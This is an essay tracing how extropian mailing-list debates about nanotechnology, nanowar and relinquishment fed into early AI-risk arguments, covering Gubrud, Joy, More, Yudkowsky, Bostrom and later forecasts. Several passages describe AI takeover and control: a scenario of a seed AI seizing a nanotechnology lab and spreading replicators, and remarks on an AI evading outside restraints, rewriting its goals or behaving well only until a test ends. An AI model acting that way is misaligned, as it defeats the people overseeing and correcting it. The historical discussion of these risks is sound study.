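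Nuclear deterrence has worked, so far as it has, because each side expects to keep enough weapons after an attack to destroy the attacker. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could weaken that expectation by making arsenals easier to find and disable, and by letting a country shelter its whole population. He concluded that deterrence would "become obsolete". He also thought AI able to run arms production without people could create much the same dilemma, even if assemblers proved unworkable.

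Yudkowsky summarized this argument in a few lines. He wrote that nanotechnology was far more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less visible warning, that it was better suited to a first strike, and that its users had more to gain. Mutual assured destruction would therefore fail, and threatened nuclear powers might attack first. "So the world will blow up," he wrote, calling this "the logical consequence". Gubrud was more hopeful. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was very refined, and doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. He also proposed remedies that Yudkowsky's message does not mention: a treaty against weapons in space, inspections to confirm that nobody was mass-producing arms, and eventually a single international security system.

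List members returned to the subject in March 2000. Burch pointed to military planners' interest in smaller and more autonomous weapons, and thought their outlook could develop into one suited to nanowar. Anders Sandberg (2000), in *Nanomilitary policy*, considered military use virtually certain, but worried more that governments would keep the defences secret and leave the public exposed. He hoped to make direct nanoweapons as politically unusable as biological ones, which could allow much of the defensive work to be done openly. Yudkowsky (2000) wished people luck in preventing nanowar, but called the task "hopeless" in the long run. He wanted nanowar delayed by at least a couple of years so that he and others could use the new computers to build AI.

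Robert Bradbury asked how anyone in their right mind could start such a war. He argued that losing would be disastrous and that the old motives for war would disappear, because the Taiwanese, for example, could build another Taiwan and give the old one to China. A member called Zero Powers asked why mutual assured destruction would not work as it had before.

Gubrud's paper contains an answer to both of them. Bradbury was looking for somebody who would prefer war to peace, but in a crisis two governments that prefer peace may still fight because each fears the other is about to strike. Bradbury counted the severe consequences of losing as a reason for restraint, but they would also make waiting more frightening. Gubrud's example was the Cuban missile crisis, which by his account came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war.

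Billy Brown made the most detailed case for defence. He expected medical research to produce immune systems against hostile nanomachines, and thought an early-warning system could detect large-scale manufacturing, which would make an overwhelming surprise attack difficult. In a gloomier message four hours later, he wrote that mature nanotechnology would favour the defence but that surviving until then "looks iffy", because the early defenders would have to protect fragile human bodies as well as stop the attack.

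Much of this depends on whether anyone could see a build-up in time. Brown's warning system and Gubrud's inspections both require it, but Yudkowsky thought the preparations would be harder to see than nuclear ones. A desktop factory would be easy to hide, but a large stock of weapons, with the materials and energy to make it, would be much harder. Nobody on the list could say how much a country would need to build before it was ready to attack.

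### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had spoken at Foresight's first conference in 1989 but lost interest after physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when he heard of progress in molecular electronics. In his April 2000 *Wired* article, he grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he feared that individuals or small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

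He thought shields would be impossible to build in time, or as dangerous as the threat, so he saw relinquishment as the only realistic course. This meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because their commercial and military uses overlap. A ban would need scientists willing to report violations and inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy.

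Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, told the list about Joy's article on 13 March and called it "very thoughtful". That night, Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff". About an hour later, a member whose name is missing from the archive wrote a longer reply, complaining that Joy had ignored the dangers of universal monitoring and the deaths among poor people if economic growth stopped. The writer also objected to arguing from the stakes without estimating the odds, and admitted having made that mistake about the Y2K computer bug. A year earlier, Leitl had argued from the stakes in much this way about gray goo.

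*Wired*'s readers were kinder to Joy. The magazine printed 85 responses, and a disappointed list member reported in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) that most were favourable. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reported that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

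More's answer was the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up such large benefits, and pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero. He considered a partial ban worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the power-hungry. He concluded that open societies should develop it faster and concentrate on defences.

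More wanted open societies to be ahead in nanotechnology so that they could protect themselves. That is a good objection to Joy's case for giving the technology up, but it is a risky plan. Gubrud thought that fear of such a lead was the strongest reason to expect an arms race. More's plan works only if defence can keep up with attack, or if rivals believe that the leader will not use its advantage.

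More and Joy also disagreed about the value of survival. More wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate and valued the free search for knowledge. He described ageing and death as an extinction that was already happening, one person at a time, and that new technology might end.

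Reynolds, the law professor from the Monterey workshop, used Joy's best precedent, the 1972 convention on biological weapons, to argue against him. In an article that Brian Atkins (2000) forwarded to the list, Reynolds and Dave Kopel argued that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention, because American compliance offered it a decisive advantage. This is strong evidence against a ban that relies on trust, but weaker evidence against the ban Joy wanted, because he was asking for very intrusive inspections and the 1972 convention had none. Reynolds and Kopel also conceded that nobody had used the weapons, and they thought political and cultural restraints were the best explanation, which gives some support to Sandberg's hope for a taboo.

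Foresight's drafters argued similarly that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Voluntary guidelines have the same problem and are easier to ignore than a ban. Merkle's answer was to stay ahead, and he said in June 2000 that vigorous open research would "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". The drafters saw reasonable arguments for and against a treaty and did not endorse one. They also invited Joy to discuss the Guidelines in May 2000, and the idea of using insurance requirements to reward compliance came from him.

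Some people supported a narrower kind of relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, to people with fewer scruples, but that giving up particular dangerous lines of work would buy time to develop defences. Max More accepted something similar among those willing to take part, and Freitas's proposed moratorium on free-living replicators was also limited in this way. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge liked the idea too, but warned against any ban whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology for themselves. A ban on replicators could easily have this problem if finding hidden replicators required nanomachines.

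## How nanotechnology risk shaped early arguments about AI

Yudkowsky had no faith in active shields and did not expect anyone to prevent nanowar for long, so he wanted to build a superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrived. He made the full case in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he was still revising in April 2001.

### AI as the remedy

He thought the present state of the world could not last, because people would eventually either destroy themselves or create a mind smarter than their own, which could prevent further disasters. He judged AI the best way to create such a mind and nanotechnology the most likely thing to kill everybody first. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

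To set a deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace. He put AI at 2020 and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, about ten years before AI. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. He didn't expect the uploading of human minds, which some people preferred, until 2040, and he thought it would be much harder to speed up. He therefore aimed for a seed AI, a program that could repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

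Under Yudkowsky's plan, volunteers would write the core software in the open. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the final stage. He guessed that $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for three years.

He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He thought the best preparation was to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers, in the hope that brute force would make up for poor design. He wanted self-sufficient "survival stations" in space as well, so that some people would outlive a nanowar.

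Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* (October 1999) gave the list the timeline he hoped for. In it, a seed AI starts to rewrite itself on the morning of 8 January 2008. By ten o'clock it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and ordered an assembler. By eleven the assembler is reproducing throughout the atmosphere, and the Singularity arrives, with "No time to panic," at two in the afternoon.

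Yudkowsky described an airborne replicator that would cover the planet before anyone noticed, which is very close to what Freitas warned of six months later. In Yudkowsky's scenario this is the good outcome, and the only difference is the motives of the AI in control. He later wrote that his early plans had not allowed for how hard it would be to get those motives right.

### Which technology should come first

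A list member called den Otter thought AI was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted den Otter's objection that an AI has a will and can keep inventing ways through any defence, whereas nanotechnology is "just stupid goo" that people could trick, avoid and destroy.

Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about deliberately designed weapons. He expected military replicators about three months after nanotechnology arrived, but shields against ordinary gray goo only after a year. He accepted that a superintelligence would be the more powerful weapon, but he saw little difference between "vaporizing the Earth and just toasting it to charcoal", and thought it mattered more that an AI could have a conscience.

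He admitted in the same message that he might not be worrying enough about people misusing AI. He hoped that an AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody could control it on the way. In his later arguments, such a jump became one of the main reasons to fear AI.

By July 2000 Yudkowsky was less sure that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly. In the thread "No nanotech before AI", he suggested that engineers might have to supervise the assembly of anything complicated, and that materials might start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and get ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, a material that started at a million dollars a gram would take six years to fall to a dollar. He still expected military trouble early, because cheap diamond would allow superior fighter jets, and mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon after. He also feared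 that governments would classify computers built with nanotechnology as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers.

In January 2001, John Marlow called nanotechnology "by far the biggest risk" but supported it because he thought its benefits were nearly limitless. He opposed building an AI brighter than people because he thought it offered "only certain disaster". Yudkowsky answered that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology". He thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and he could see no way to develop nanotechnology that did not end in a short war.

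He then gave humanity's chance of survival as the product of the probabilities that AI comes first, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to create AI succeeds in making it friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 50%, 80% and 50%. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. If a crash programme raised the chance that AI comes first to 70%, but made the builders so careless that their chance of making it friendly fell to 30%, the chance of survival would drop to about 17%.

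The formula also assumes that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first, a much gloomier view than Gubrud's. If humanity instead had a 60% chance of surviving the arrival of nanotechnology, it would still have to face AI afterwards, so at the same odds its overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%. If AI came first and then kept nanotechnology under control, the chance would be 40%. On these figures Yudkowsky was right to want AI first, even though he exaggerated the danger of nanotechnology.

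But the answer changes if the extra years make AI safer. If those years raised the builders' chance of success from 50% to 90%, the chance of surviving with nanotechnology first would be 43%, slightly better than with AI first. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to make AI less safe, because anyone with a nanocomputer could create an AI by brute force, with "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom". That was a fair worry, although his own fallback plan also relied on brute force on a nanocomputer.

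### From Foresight to the Singularity Institute

The Foresight Institute was one of the places where people met to discuss these questions. Its gathering of 19–21 May 2000 was called "Confronting Singularity", and the list of planned topics covered AI at length. Peter Voss, an AI developer, was to lead a session on runaway AI. In his notes, he assumed that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. He thought such an AI could reprogram its own main goals, and he found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart it.

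Bostrom had a session on machine intelligence, with Minsky as a possible co-leader. It was to cover whether a self-improving AI would keep improving rapidly or run into diminishing returns, and how much nanotechnology would help by providing faster computers and detailed scans of living brains. Hanson's session was on whether economic growth could accelerate dramatically. Hall, who wanted machines with a real sense of right and wrong, warned against creating "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths". He doubted that fixed rules would constrain them, since companies already hire the best minds to get around tax law.

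At the same gathering, Merkle had engineering designs for guarding against gray goo. Voss had nothing comparable for runaway AI and thought the best anyone could do was use philosophy and psychology to predict what values a rational AI would develop.

In *extropian sociality*, Broderick (2000), an Australian writer on the list, reported meeting Yudkowsky, Burch and Hanson at the event. Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that, as he understood it, the danger of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason they founded the institute. *The Plan to Singularity* supports his account.

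In November 2000 Spike Jones asked the list how the new institute would keep its work safe. He said that whenever he heard Drexler or Merkle speak, they mentioned safeguards such as the broadcast architecture. He asked what the institute's counterpart was, and whether its staff could "hit the off switch" if something went wrong. Jones was explicitly holding an AI project to the standard that Foresight had set for nanotechnology, which is good evidence that nanotechnology risk served as a template for early arguments about AI. Samantha Atkins replied that she knew of no way to be really safe around a superintelligence.

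Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a book-length proposal for giving an AI goals that it would want to keep as it rewrote itself. Merkle's safeguard keeps a machine's instructions outside the machine. The same approach wouldn't work for an AI because its intelligence has to be part of it, and a clever enough AI might get around any outside restraint, so Yudkowsky tried to put the safeguard in its motives.

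The comparison with nanotechnology fails here because a replicator has no goals or strategy. It cannot persuade its keepers to supply a missing "vitamin", or behave well only until a test is over. Freitas could use gray goo's need for energy and materials to estimate how fast it would spread, but such physical limits are little help in predicting what an AI would choose to do.

The idea of a runaway AI also had sources outside nanotechnology. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an advanced enough machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. Like self-replication, this process is self-reinforcing, but a replicator's copies are no smarter than the original. Yudkowsky later examined Good's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Vinge popularised the Singularity in 1993. Yudkowsky's model for a seed AI was Eurisko, a program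 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and circuit design.

Yudkowsky was interested in superhuman intelligence before fear of nanowar led him to try to achieve it ahead of nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter he copied to the list in November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) described intelligence enhancement as "far more powerful" than the material abundance people usually expected from nanotechnology.

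### Bostrom's list of existential risks

Bostrom put both dangers into a general theory in *Existential Risks* (2002). He presented an early version at Foresight's gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas, Gubrud, Hanson and Joy, among others. He defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%.

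He ranked the sudden disasters that might end intelligent life roughly by probability, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that everyone is living in a computer simulation that somebody might switch off third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. Accidental gray goo was sixth because careful engineers could avoid it, although he warned that military pressure might stop them from being careful.

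Bostrom put misuse first because he expected a destructive replicator to be much easier to build than a shield against it, so there would probably be a period with no defence against the weapon. Like Joy, he thought the technology would be harder to police than nuclear weapons.

His remedy was "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought some people would evade a ban on anything profitable, and with free-living replicators a single violation could be fatal. In his view, people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrived than over whether they arrived. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many governments or groups could attack.

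He wanted superintelligence early for much the same reason as Yudkowsky. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that it could shorten the period without defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was that nanotechnology would make uploading easier, which would matter if uploading were the better route to superintelligence. In arguing for speed, he did not consider whether a delay would give people time to learn how to program a superintelligence well.

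Bostrom also accepted the use of force. If a country insisted on developing assemblers without adequate controls, he thought other countries should press it to join a system of regulation, then threaten it, and as a last resort strike first. The principles in his paper cover every existential risk, but he developed his arguments for striking first and for putting defences first mainly by discussing nanotechnology.

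### The forecasts and nanotechnology's fall in rank

In January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Major Technologies* that he expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody succeeded quickly with AI. A recent satirical post on the EA Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes the dates he gave early that year. He expected nanowar before 2015, and possibly as soon as 2003. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for seed AI, but that his own project might manage it by 2006. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival.

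Neither the predicted nanowar nor the early AI arrived. In 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel cites these forecasts as a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky's present estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. The institute had also called its date "only a guess", and Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

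Drexler's forecasts were no more accurate. Elon University preserves his 1993 prediction that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015 and that a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. In a retrospective linked from *a double feature on the extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok scored predictions that Drexler, Szabo and five others had made in 1995, and Drexler came last. He had expected assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients by 2026, and none exists. Some of his other predictions were right, including one in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within a decade.

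Vinge's forecast has lasted better, partly because it was so broad. In notes for the talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

As the predicted dates for nanotechnology passed, it moved down the lists of dangers. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from nanotechnology weapons, 5% from superintelligent AI, and 0.5% from nanotechnology accidents. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI within a century at one in ten. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, so it presumably falls under the one in fifty he allowed for other man-made risks. The survey was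 informal and asked only about extinction, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Ord's, but nanotechnology clearly fell in rank relative to AI.

Some of that change may come from how people classify risks. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that developed nanotechnology and multiplied economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week. If such an AI then used its machines to kill everyone, people would classify the disaster under AI rather than nanotechnology.

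In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online, introduced by Voss. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project and expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply. Bostrom proposed something similar for assemblers in 2002. The approach is more practical for AI, at least while the most powerful systems need enormous data centres, because inspectors could find those much more easily than a hidden nanotechnology laboratory.

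Max More replied, much as he had to Joy, that everyone now alive will die of ageing unless technology prevents it. The debate also produced a proposal for a "technological immune system" made up of many partial defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Drexler had earlier compared his active shield to an immune system.

The satirical post uses the missed dates to mock arguments from enormous stakes. Its writer supposes that rushing to build friendly AI has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² future lives. The expected gain is a trillion lives, which at $3,000 a life would justify spending $3 quadrillion. The writer then claims at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of building the AI personally, in ten or twenty years, for $1 million a year. That chance is worth 10,000 expected lives, or $30 million at the same rate, which is more than the project would cost. One commenter drew a serious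 point from the post, that people who argue about AI risk often treat informal reasoning as if it were as reliable as mathematics.

The joke is a better criticism of invented probabilities than of concern about AI, because AI, unlike assemblers, has arrived. Companies now sell AI systems that do much of the work of skilled programmers and researchers, and Yudkowsky's date of 2020 for seed AI looks wrong by years rather than decades. The failure of his nanotechnology forecast undercuts his original case for hurrying, though it does not show that AI is safe. In 1999, he gave the threat of nanowar as his reason for saying that people could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got.
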